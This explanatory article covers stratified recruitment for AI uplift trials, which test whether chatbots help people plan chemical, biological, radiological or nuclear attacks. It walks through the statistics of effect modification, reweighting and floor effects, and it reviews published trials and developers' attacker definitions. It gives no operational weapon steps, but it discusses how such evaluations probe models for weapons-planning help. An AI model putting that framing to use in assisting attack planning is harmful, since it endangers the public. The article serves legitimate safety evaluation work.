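# Stratified recruitment for AI uplift trials: choosing participants to match modeled attackers

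## What is an AI uplift trial, and why does it matter who takes part?

An AI uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the system, then compare the two groups' results. The method comes from medicine, and researchers now apply it to AI in programming, law and education. Researchers also use some of these trials to test whether a chatbot would help someone with little training through steps towards a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack, beyond what a search engine already offers. Participants in those trials work on safe stand-ins for the real steps. Developers act on the results. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that an unreleased Amazon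 model improved novices' plans for radiological attacks. Amazon retrained the model not to give that kind of help and updated its content filter before wider release.

The volunteers are mostly students and other law-abiding people. Would-be attackers may know either more or less than they do. If AI helps people at some skill levels more than others, a trial with the wrong mix of skills will misestimate how much AI helps attackers. Stratified recruitment is a proposed correction in which researchers sort candidates into skill groups (strata) by measured traits such as training or laboratory experience, and decide in advance how many to enrol from each. They can choose those numbers to match a modeled attacker profile, which is an assumed breakdown of would-be attackers by skill group. Survey researchers have long sampled by strata, but no published uplift trial appears to have recruited to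 a full attacker profile.

### Two arms and an outcome

Uplift is the difference in performance that access to the AI system makes, compared with a stated alternative such as the internet alone. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Gipiškis and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "treatment effect" because "uplift" suggests improvement, which a trial may not find. As used here, uplift can be zero or negative.

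Researchers call the two groups of participants arms. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for AI evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), describes the usual design, in which one arm can use AI tools and the control arm has only basic internet access. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this design by the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted five biology laboratory tasks without instruction. The 76 people in the control arm had search engines, online textbooks and videos, on laptops that blocked AI tools. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each came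 from. In the AI arm 5.2% of participants completed all three, compared with 6.6% in the control arm, so the uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, a difference well within chance. Gupta and colleagues used a more subjective outcome. Their experts rated written plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, also without knowing who had used the model.

Researchers assign participants at random because they can observe each person's result with AI or without it, but not both. If participants chose their own group, the more motivated ones might choose AI, and the comparison would mix the effect of their motivation with the effect of the AI. Random assignment balances patience, dexterity, prior knowledge and unmeasured traits across the two groups on average. The difference between the groups' results then estimates the average effect of AI access for the people enrolled, provided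 the control group doesn't use AI outside the trial.

Random assignment doesn't ensure that a trial's results apply to people outside it. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* that results would carry over directly if the participants were a random sample of the population of interest, but participation depends on whom the researchers invite and who agrees. Active Site advertised around Boston and needed people who could spare four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. It randomized participants only after this selection.

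### When the effect depends on skill

An unrepresentative sample can bias an uplift trial's result when the size of the AI's effect depends on participants' traits, which are then called effect modifiers. If AI instead raised everyone's chance of success by ten percentage points, any sample would show that increase. In clinical research, a trial's result can be a biased estimate for the target population when effect modifiers are distributed differently in the trial and in that population (Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues, 2022, *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications*).

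Take an invented trial of 200 people, in which AI helps the half-trained a great deal and everyone else very little.

| Skill group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Effect (t_h) | Share of sample (q_h) | Share of modeled attackers (W_h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 80% | 30% |
| Half-trained | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 15% | 50% |
| Experts | 90% | 92% | 2 points | 5% | 20% |

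The trial would report an average uplift of 6.2 percentage points, with AI raising the sample's overall success rate from 10.6% to 16.8%. Among the modeled attackers, AI raises the rate from 33.6% to 49.6%, so the true uplift is 16 points, more than twice as much. This error comes from the mismatch between the sample and the attackers, although nobody made a mistake in running the trial. The direction of the error depends on how researchers express uplift. The trial greatly understates it as a difference but slightly overstates it as a ratio, because AI multiplies the success rate by nearly 1.6 in the sample and by just under 1.5 among the modeled attackers.

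The half-trained people gain most because they are near-threshold participants, meaning their unaided chance of success is not close to zero or one, so help can change the outcome. Someone who knows most of a procedure but gets stuck at one step may succeed if the AI supplies that step. The same help is less likely to change the outcome for a beginner, who gets stuck at every step, or an expert, who would succeed without it.

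Gupta and colleagues used similar reasoning to recruit what they call a "marginal risk population". For most kinds of weapon, they required at least one college-level course in a relevant science and excluded anyone with a completed degree in it. They argue that people with no training cannot turn instructions into action, while people with more training can already plan an attack unaided. They also say that including skilled people would inflate the measured uplift, which is doubtful for a randomized comparison. Skilled people would be in both arms, so their existing ability would cancel out, and their small gains would lower the average. The argument about beginners also holds only for AI of limited ability, since a system that could guide a novice past every obstacle would produce large uplift in people who have almost no chance of succeeding unaided.

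Who counts as near-threshold depends on the task as well as the person. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, three of the five participants who had only the internet finished the task within two attempts, with some expert help when they got stuck. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that a task most controls can complete will hide uplift. If 90% succeed unaided, for example, AI can raise the success rate by at most ten percentage points. They therefore want tasks that almost no control participant can finish, which seems too strict. Active Site's core tasks came close to that standard, and so few people in either arm passed that the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect.

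### Two ways to correct the mix

The 16-point figure in the example comes from a weighted average:

effect among modeled attackers = sum over skill groups of W_h × t_h

Here h is a skill group, W_h is its share of modeled attackers, and t_h is the effect in that group (its success rate with AI minus its success rate without). In the example, this gives (0.30 × 2) + (0.50 × 30) + (0.20 × 2) = 16. Dahabreh, Haneuse and colleagues (2019), in *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial*, derive the general version, which weights the average result for each type of person by that type's share of the target population.

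If both arms have the same mix of groups, the trial's average uses the sample shares instead, giving the sum of q_h × t_h. The error is the attacker-weighted average minus the trial's average, which equals the sum of (W_h − q_h) × t_h. It is zero when the sample shares equal the attacker shares. It is also zero when t_h is the same in every group, because the differences in shares add up to zero. Recruiting by skill is therefore useful only to the extent that the effect varies with skill.

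One remedy is to enrol each group in proportion to its share of the modeled attackers. Out of 200 participants, the researchers would take 60 beginners, 100 half-trained people and 40 experts. Each q_h then equals W_h, so the trial's plain average needs no reweighting.

Alternatively, they can keep the sample of 160 beginners, 30 half-trained people and ten experts, and reweight it by counting each participant W_h/q_h times.

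| Skill group | People enrolled | Weight (W_h/q_h) | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 160 | 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 | 60 |
| Half-trained | 30 | 0.50/0.15 = 3.33 | 100 |
| Experts | 10 | 0.20/0.05 = 4 | 40 |

The weighted sample has the same skill mix as the attackers, and its average uplift is again 16 points. Ling and colleagues write the weight as the odds that a person with given traits belongs to the target population rather than to the trial. With skill groups, those odds equal W_h/q_h times a constant, which cancels out of the weighted average. Reweighting reduces precision because the estimate now depends more heavily on 30 half-trained people and ten experts.

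Reweighting also cannot make up for a group that the trial left out. If q_h is zero, the weight is undefined and there is no result to apply it to. Ling and colleagues give the example of a trial limited to people with a body mass index above 35, which cannot yield an estimate for people below 35. Similarly, a trial that enrols only novices cannot yield an estimate for a profile that includes experts unless someone assumes a value for the effect among experts.

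### Stratified recruitment and stratified randomization

Stratified recruitment and stratified randomization are separate procedures, despite their similar names. Stratified recruitment determines who is in the trial. After those people have enrolled, stratified randomization assigns them to the arms separately within each group, so that the arms resemble each other.

In the invented trial, assigning each of the ten experts by coin toss would split them eight to two or worse about one time in nine. Stratified randomization puts five in each arm every time. But the sample still has only ten experts out of 200 participants, so its average uplift is still the wrong estimate for the modeled attackers. Raising the number of experts to 40 would require a change in recruitment.

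Active Site's trial used stratified randomization only to make sure there was enough laboratory space. Hong and colleagues grouped participants by whether they preferred morning or afternoon sessions, not by skill, and randomized within each group. This did not affect which 153 people took part. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend a more useful version, in which researchers measure expertise and familiarity with AI beforehand and randomize within groups based on those traits. This complements stratified recruitment, because researchers can estimate the effect in a skill group only if both arms include people from it.

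### Stand-ins for attackers

Even when researchers match the mix of skills well, the participants are still stand-ins for attackers. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. The experts said malicious actors are impossible to recruit, so researchers must use students, professionals or specialists, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. Romero-Severson and colleagues call a truly representative sample "probably impossible" and advise researchers to record who their participants were in as much detail as ethics rules allow.

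Any figure for attackers is therefore a transported estimate, an effect calculated for one population from a trial on another. Clinical researchers make such estimates too, but they can usually get the target population's mix from patient records and can sometimes check the result against that population's outcomes. Uplift researchers have neither records nor outcomes for attackers, so they take the shares W_h from a model of who might attack. To apply t_h to attackers, they must also assume that AI changes a participant's chances as much as it would change those of an attacker in the same skill group, which no trial on volunteers can test.

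An attacker might spend months learning to get good answers out of a chatbot, or might give up sooner than a volunteer who is paid to take part and gets a bonus for finishing. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that had a researcher on the Active Site trial, notes that uplift trials measure a model's capability combined with people's ability to use it, and that many participants may be slow to learn. In that trial, 40% of participants with AI access never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Recruiters cannot select for an attacker's motives, but they can measure how well candidates use AI, and could define skill groups by that ability as well as by scientific training.

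## Who has taken part so far, and did AI help some skill groups more than others?

Most participants in published uplift trials on biological weapons were students or others with little laboratory training. OpenAI's 2024 study appears to be the only one that gave the same tasks to experts and students, and it was too small to show whether AI helped either group more. Active Site looked for such differences among its novices and found none distinguishable from chance, but their experience was so similar that it was unlikely to find any. Even in Amazon's study, most of the 527 participants had similar levels of training. Research on office work and programming covers a wider range of skill, but its results conflict.

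### Experts and students in 2024

For the trial in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. This was a simple form of stratified recruitment, meant to show how AI affected people with different expertise rather than to match a modeled attacker. OpenAI randomized each group separately, so 25 experts and 25 students had GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest had only the internet.

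Participants answered five written questions, covering stages from choosing a biological weapon to releasing it, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Average completeness rose by 0.82 points among the experts and 0.41 among the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance.

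The experts' accuracy rose over three times as much as the students', but the gap may come from the model rather than the experts' training, because OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. OpenAI declines to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

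Even with the same model for everyone, 100 people would have been too few. When researchers split N people evenly between two arms, the standard error of the overall effect (its typical chance error) is

2 × SD / √N

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they vary. To compare the effects in two equal groups, researchers must estimate each effect from half the people and then subtract one from the other, which combines the errors of both. The standard error of that difference is

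4 × SD / √N

which is twice as large. Because precision grows only with the square root of the sample, detecting a difference between groups takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. With 100 people the standard error of the difference is 0.4 SD, and the experts' gain would have had to exceed the students' by about 0.8 SD to reach significance. If scores had a standard deviation of two points, for example, that would be a difference of 1.6 points. OpenAI observed 0.63.

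In the same year, RAND published a red-team study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in which 15 teams of several types played the part of attackers. According to OpenAI, RAND concluded that language models did not yet increase access to information about biological attacks. OpenAI thinks its own, slightly more positive reading may differ because RAND used teams instead of individuals, gave them much more time, and did not have the research version of GPT-4.

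Testing teams may better reflect how some attackers would work, but it makes skill groups harder to compare. Each team produces one result, so a trial with 15 teams has only 15 independent outcomes, however many people take part. Dividing those outcomes by team type and AI access leaves very few in each category.

### Active Site's novices

In Active Site's 2025 trial, Hong and colleagues tested participants on laboratory work instead of written answers. They admitted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques required. Of the 153 people enrolled, 81% were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences, about a third from other scientific or technical fields, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. On a 30-point survey of biology experience, the control arm averaged 4.4 and the AI arm 5.0. But the 127 participants who took a nonverbal reasoning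 test at the end averaged about 115, above the population norm of 100.

On the core sequence of tasks, 5.2% of participants succeeded with AI and 6.6% without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from minus 9.9 to plus 6.9 percentage points, so the trial didn't rule out that AI doubled the success rate. The largest difference on a single task was in cell culture, which involves keeping human cells alive over several generations. In that task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). This means that if AI had no effect, there would be a 5.9% chance of a difference at least this favourable to AI, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

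Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the cell culture rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks because participants dropped out after randomization. If AI affected who stayed, the people left in the two arms might no longer have been comparable.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether AI helped some participants more than others, but they could do this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. Their tests compare odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds with AI were about 1.8 times the odds without it. For each trait, the middle column below gives the number this ratio is multiplied by when a participant is one standard deviation higher on that trait. A value of 1 means the effect of AI doesn't depend on the trait, and a value below 1 means AI helps people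 less as the trait increases.

| Trait | Change in AI's odds ratio per standard deviation (95% CI) | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |
| Biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
| Experience with AI models | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |

Hong and colleagues identified no subgroup with a substantially different effect, but the intervals are too wide to show that the effects were similar. With each additional standard deviation of biology experience, AI's odds ratio could plausibly fall by two-thirds or rise by a third. The central estimates for both kinds of experience suggest, if anything, that AI helped less experienced participants more. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the researchers propose that experts get more from AI because they can ask precise questions and spot wrong answers.

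A trait can predict success without being an effect modifier. In cell culture, for example, each additional standard deviation in reasoning score nearly doubled the odds of success in both arms, so AI's odds ratio stayed about the same.

Even with an unchanged odds ratio, the uplift in percentage points depends on a participant's starting chance of success. If AI multiplies everyone's odds by 1.8, someone with a 50% chance rises to 64%, a gain of 14 points. Someone starting at 5% gains less than four points, and someone starting at 95% gains about two. So even if all three traits had ratios of exactly 1, near-threshold participants would still gain the most percentage points, and the mix of skills in the sample would affect the average.

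### Why a narrow sample hides differences

To learn whether AI's effect changes with experience, researchers have to compare its effect on more and less experienced people. If everyone has had nearly the same experience, that comparison has little to work with. For a numerical outcome, the standard error of the change in effect per unit of experience is approximately

2 × SD / (s × √N)

where s is the standard deviation of experience in the sample. Halving the spread of experience doubles the standard error, and only four times as many participants would make up for it.

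In Active Site's sample, s was about 4.65 points on the 30-point survey, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less. If the participants had been spread evenly from 0 to 30, s would have been about 8.7. By this formula, 153 evenly spread participants would estimate the change in effect as precisely as roughly 530 participants with Active Site's spread. This calculation is only a guide because it assumes that the effect changes steadily with experience and that outcomes vary equally at every level.

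We also can't learn from the trial how much AI helps people well above the two-week limit. If we extend the interval for biology experience to someone four standard deviations above the average, with a survey score of about 23, AI's odds ratio could be anywhere from one seventy-fifth to 3.4 times its value for the average participant. The effect also might not change steadily with experience. In the first section's invented example, AI raised success by two points among beginners and 30 points among the half-trained, so a trial of beginners alone would have missed the larger effect.

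Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether novices could do the work with AI, so none of this was a mistake in carrying out the trial. They chose a sample of about 150 only to compare the arms, expecting success on the core sequence to rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. The summary in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the method could be extended to people at other skill levels, such as PhD students.

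### When the AI was wrong

Researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio later studied the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why AI had not helped Active Site's participants more (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026). They concentrated on a task in which participants joined pieces of DNA. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to pick the right pieces from a set of 17 and choose a method of joining them.

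The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that they then used those. By the new count, 27 people used wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded in the laboratory.

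The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who picked the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper estimate. Still, the new count makes it much less likely that lack of manual skill explains most of the failures. The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they handle badly written questions better.

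The value of unreliable advice depends on the skill of the person receiving it. With the 2025 models, someone with a year or two of training might have noticed that the recommended pieces could not work, and so gained more than a novice who followed the advice. Active Site's trial had almost no participants with that background, so its results can't confirm this. If a newer model answers even a vague question correctly, such training adds less and novices may gain more. A trial's estimates for each skill group may therefore not hold for newer models.

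### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices far more in a study done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten had backgrounds outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), mostly in subjects such as English, psychology and film. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, with or without AI, and the longest task had a 13-hour limit.

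Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, which is about three and a half times as high, or 12 percentage points higher. The paper describes participants with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Researchers can't use the two cohorts to compare AI's effect across skill groups. The non-STEM participants answered short questions while the STEM participants did long coding or design tasks, so any difference in uplift could come from the tasks. On the one task where AI gave no advantage, participants with AI scored 53% and those without it 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the task's setup was the reason, since everyone received the key scientific paper at the start.

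Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert results. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts using the internet scored 22%. The comparison favours the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. No expert used AI, so the comparison doesn't show how much it would have helped experts.

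The AI models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one molecular biology test in the paper, AI alone scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%. Many of these participants therefore failed to get answers that the models could give, and some had evaluated language models before, so they were probably not the least capable users. Skill with AI may change its effect as much as knowledge of biology does, but the published results don't group participants by AI skill.

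The pilot at Los Alamos was even smaller. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten laboratory employees who had never done hands-on biology and put five in each arm. Three of the five with AI completed a three-day task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, the AI arm would still lead by at least that much about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people had succeeded with AI. The paper reports three successes in the control arm but describes only one after the first attempt, which would make two. Five people per arm were too few to compare skill groups, and the expert help that participants received probably raised success in both arms.

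### A test that almost everyone failed

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the most recent trials, which the company ran before releasing Beam for anyone to download. The 20 participants had non-STEM backgrounds and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model that was already available. They had five hours to write a plan for making a biological weapon, with no laboratory work. An expert then marked each plan against 14 weighted criteria.

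The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, so the median in both groups was zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been 1.1.

This is a floor effect. When a test is so hard that most people get the lowest possible score, it can't distinguish someone who almost succeeded from someone who had no idea where to begin. One model might have helped its users considerably more than the other, but both groups would still score zero if neither reached the first point on the scale. Each additional participant of the same kind would add little information, because most of them would also score zero.

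The trial had no arm without AI, so it didn't measure uplift as defined here, but its scores do set an upper limit. Nobody can score below zero, so AI cannot have raised a group's average by more than the group's average score with AI. For these 20 people on this test, that limit was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi.

Reflection AI goes further and concludes that neither model materially helps novices who want to make a biological weapon. Ten people per model are too few to support that conclusion, because if one person in ten does well, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A developer worried about rare but successful attackers should want to know much more about the person who scored 56. The result also provides no evidence about people with a year or two of relevant study, who might have started above zero and made more use of the model's help.

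Floor effects can create an apparent difference between skill groups or hide a real one. Suppose AI gets both beginners and half-trained people two steps further through a ten-step task, but only those who reach the tenth step count as successful. The half-trained go from the eighth step to the tenth and succeed, while the beginners go from the second to the fourth and still fail. The trial would show uplift only among the half-trained, although both groups made the same progress. A ceiling effect is the opposite problem, in which a task is so easy that it hides uplift.

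The measured effect of AI in Active Site's results depended heavily on the outcome chosen, even though the participants were the same. In cell culture, 55% succeeded without AI, which left plenty of room for improvement, and AI raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points. In the core sequence, under 7% succeeded without AI, and the results showed no sign of improvement with it. Hong and colleagues partly got around this floor effect by dividing the tasks into steps and recording how far each person got. The AI arm was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps. It is less clear whether that lead matters for security, because an attacker would have to complete the whole process to have a weapon.

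A trial with several skill groups therefore needs an outcome on which each group has room to improve. Partial scores help, but Beam's scale included them and 17 of the 20 people still scored zero. Researchers would probably need tasks of varying difficulty, and every group would have to attempt the same ones. Otherwise, differences between groups would be as hard to interpret as those between the two cohorts in the computer study.

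### Who gains from AI in other work

Outside weapons research, several experiments have found that AI helps weaker performers most. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), a guide to research on AI at work, consultants who had performed below average improved by 43% and those above average by 17%. In a study of 5,179 customer support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% overall. Newer and less skilled agents gained about 30%, while experienced ones gained little.

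The 43% and 17% gains are relative to different starting scores, so they are not directly comparable as amounts of improvement. The weaker consultants still gained more points unless the stronger ones started with more than two and a half times their score. Part of the difference may also be regression to the mean. People who score badly on one test tend to do somewhat better on the next, with or without AI, because some of them had a bad day the first time. A below-average consultant at a leading firm is also not a novice, so this experiment too covers a limited range of skill.

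Evidence from programming appears to point the other way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a system that writes and runs code for its users. Sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject of the work. *Who the Agent Rewards* reports that users rated as novices had a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in about 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate and expert users. Novices also abandoned 19% of their sessions with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

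The guide attributes the disagreement to whether the person or the AI supplies the judgment. An assistant that suggests good replies to customers gives new employees knowledge they lack. A coding system needs someone to decide what to build and to notice when the result is wrong, which favours people who understand the problem. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the fact that Active Site's novices often failed to catch the wrong advice they received. It also suggests that different skill groups could benefit more on different tasks in the same trial, if AI could supply the answer to one task but needed careful direction on another.

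But Anthropic's success rates don't show that experts gain more from AI, because there was no comparison group working without it. Suppose novices would succeed at 1% of these tasks without AI and 15% with it, while experts would succeed at 25% without it and 30% with it. The experts still succeed twice as often with AI, but it has helped the novices by 14 percentage points and the experts by five. If the experts would have succeeded only 10% of the time without AI, it has helped them more, by 20 points. Either case would produce the success rates that Anthropic observed. The expertise ratings are also a problem because they were based on how people behaved in the sessions, and someone whose session was going badly may have looked like a novice for that reason.

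AI can even make experts perform worse. In a randomized trial by METR, which *Who the Agent Rewards* also describes, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools, though they believed AI had made them faster. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, on a task chosen to be just beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Newer systems would probably do better on the same tasks, but a trial of experts still has to allow for a negative effect.

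Recruiters therefore can't assume that one skill group will gain most and recruit only from that group. Suppose half the modeled attackers are novices and half have a relevant degree, and a trial of novices alone finds an uplift of 10 percentage points. If AI helps the graduates by only 4 points, the average uplift among the modeled attackers is 7 points, so the trial's estimate is too high. If AI helps the graduates by 20 points, the average is 15 points, and the estimate is a third too low.

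Stratified recruitment is most useful when AI's effect differs greatly between skill groups, whichever group gains more. The existing weapons trials don't show how large that difference is. To find out, researchers need at least some participants from each group to do the same tasks with the same model.

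## How is a modeled attacker turned into recruitment groups?

To match participants to a modeled attacker, researchers first describe who they are worried about. They then list the traits that might change how much AI helps that person, keep the ones they can measure in a volunteer, and use them to sort candidates into a few skill groups. Finally, they estimate each group's share of would-be attackers. This step is the hardest because nobody has good data on who would attempt an attack, and researchers disagree about whether beginners or trained people matter more. Amazon's study came closest to following all of these steps. Gupta and colleagues recruited from a single skill band for each type of weapon, so they had no shares to estimate.

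### Who developers are worried about

AI developers' safety frameworks set out the capabilities that call for extra safeguards and describe the attackers the developers have in mind. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* summarises its definition. OpenAI was still applying its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in 2026, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the relevant threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's.

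| Developer | Attacker in the threshold that covers known biological weapons |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate STEM degree |
| OpenAI | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| Google | Attackers with low to medium resources |
| Amazon | Anyone who is not an expert in the subject |

These definitions would lead to different samples. Someone with a biology degree fits Anthropic's definition well, but Amazon excluded such people from the biological part of its study. Reflection AI's 20 "novices" had no STEM background, so they probably lacked the basic technical knowledge that OpenAI expects of a novice. Reflection AI says it chose a novice attacker to provide the most convincing evidence to the widest range of people, a reason based on persuading readers rather than on who is likely to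 attack.

Google defines its attacker by resources instead of skill. Recruiters can't select volunteers for the money and equipment an attacker would have, but researchers can write a budget into the task. The modeled attacker can also vary with the type of attack. For cyberattacks, Amazon's framework describes a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate-level understanding of the field.

Developers also worry about more capable attackers. Anthropic has a separate threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where the attacker is a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace the world-leading specialist that such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The policy's version history also lists a threshold from March 2025 for moderately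 resourced state programmes (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions both people with minimal expertise and highly skilled actors.

A trial of novices can inform only some of these thresholds. The definitions also don't give the share of attackers at each skill level, so a recruiter who wants to match a full profile needs another source for those shares.

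### How Amazon chose its participants

Gupta and colleagues turned "non-expert" into a minimum and a maximum level of education for each type of weapon.

| Type of weapon | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished major or minor in the field, or equivalent experience |
| Biological | One college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished major or minor in the field, or equivalent experience |
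| Radiological | One college-level course that covered radiation | An unfinished major or minor in physics or a related field, with some coursework on radiation or nuclear science |
| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

They set no minimum for nuclear weapons because introductory courses teach little about weapon design. They also considered smuggling the main risk, and no ordinary course covers that.

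The researchers invited more than 7,000 people through professors, mailing lists and social media. Over 2,000 registered and completed a survey about their degree, relevant courses and experience with language models. The researchers checked every registrant by hand and assigned those who qualified to a type of weapon based on what they had studied. The paper gives the final number of participants as 527, about a quarter of those who registered, although the groups in its results table add up to 531.

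For each type of weapon, one group planned an attack without the model and another planned one with it. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. The researchers tried to give all three groups a similar mix of experience with language models.

Every participant also received a profile, about a page long, of the attacker they were to imagine being. The researchers based these profiles on real types of attacker and included a life history, radicalisation and motives. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, the attacker was a lone extremist with $7,500. For nuclear weapons, it was a smuggler with $75,000. Participants then wrote their plans in the first person. The personas gave everyone the same goal and budget, which makes the plans easier to compare, but they didn't change what participants knew or give them an extremist's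 patience or contacts.

To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and amount to at least 10% of the rating scale. It also had to appear both in plans that participants wrote from scratch with the model and in plans they revised with it. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

It's hard to know why, because each type of weapon had its own participants, entry requirements and task. The model may have had more knowledge of radiological weapons, or the participants in that group may have been better able to use its help. A course on radiation is more specialised than one in chemistry, so the people who had taken it may have been further along in their training.

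The study also can't show whether AI's effect rises or falls with skill, because it covered only one narrow band of skill for each weapon. For example, a five-point improvement in plans among people with some coursework would be consistent with no improvement for untrained people and 15 points for graduates, or with ten points for untrained people and none for graduates. Gupta and colleagues had recorded participants' courses, so they could have compared people who had taken one course with people halfway through a degree, but they report results only by type of weapon. In their conclusion, they recommend recruiting people who vary in technical background, education and familiarity with the subject, though their own sample varied only a little in these ways.

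### Amazon's reasons for excluding skilled people

Gupta and colleagues' claim that skilled people would inflate the result is wrong for a randomized comparison, because existing ability cancels out between the groups. The claim is more plausible for some of the study's other measures, which had no comparison group. For instance, the researchers averaged experts' estimates of the chance that each model-assisted plan would succeed in delivering a weapon, and compared that average with the record of past plots. Skilled participants would have raised the average even if the model had not helped them.

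Participants who revised their plans had access to the model and up to four more hours. No group revised without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. If skilled people used that time better, including them would have exaggerated the model's effect. A group that revised without the model would have solved this problem without excluding anyone.

Gupta and colleagues also give a much better reason for excluding skilled people, which is that testing them answers a different policy question. Under most safety frameworks, the question is whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a serious threat, and a result for experts doesn't answer that. In effect, Amazon gave experts a share of zero because of the question it was asking, which is reasonable as long as nobody reads the result as an estimate for all attackers.

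Amazon's cutoff is harder to defend because it excluded all recent biology graduates from the biological study. These graduates are not usually experts and probably could not plan a biological attack unaided. They may well be near-threshold participants, for whom help could matter most.

### From traits to skill groups

Recruiters need to group participants by traits that change AI's effect, but there is little evidence about which traits do. An appendix to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, based on interviews with people who had run uplift studies, says the effect could depend on many traits in ways researchers do not yet fully understand. It suggests recording participants' education, previous work in chemistry or biology, experience with AI, and results on cognitive or behavioural tests.

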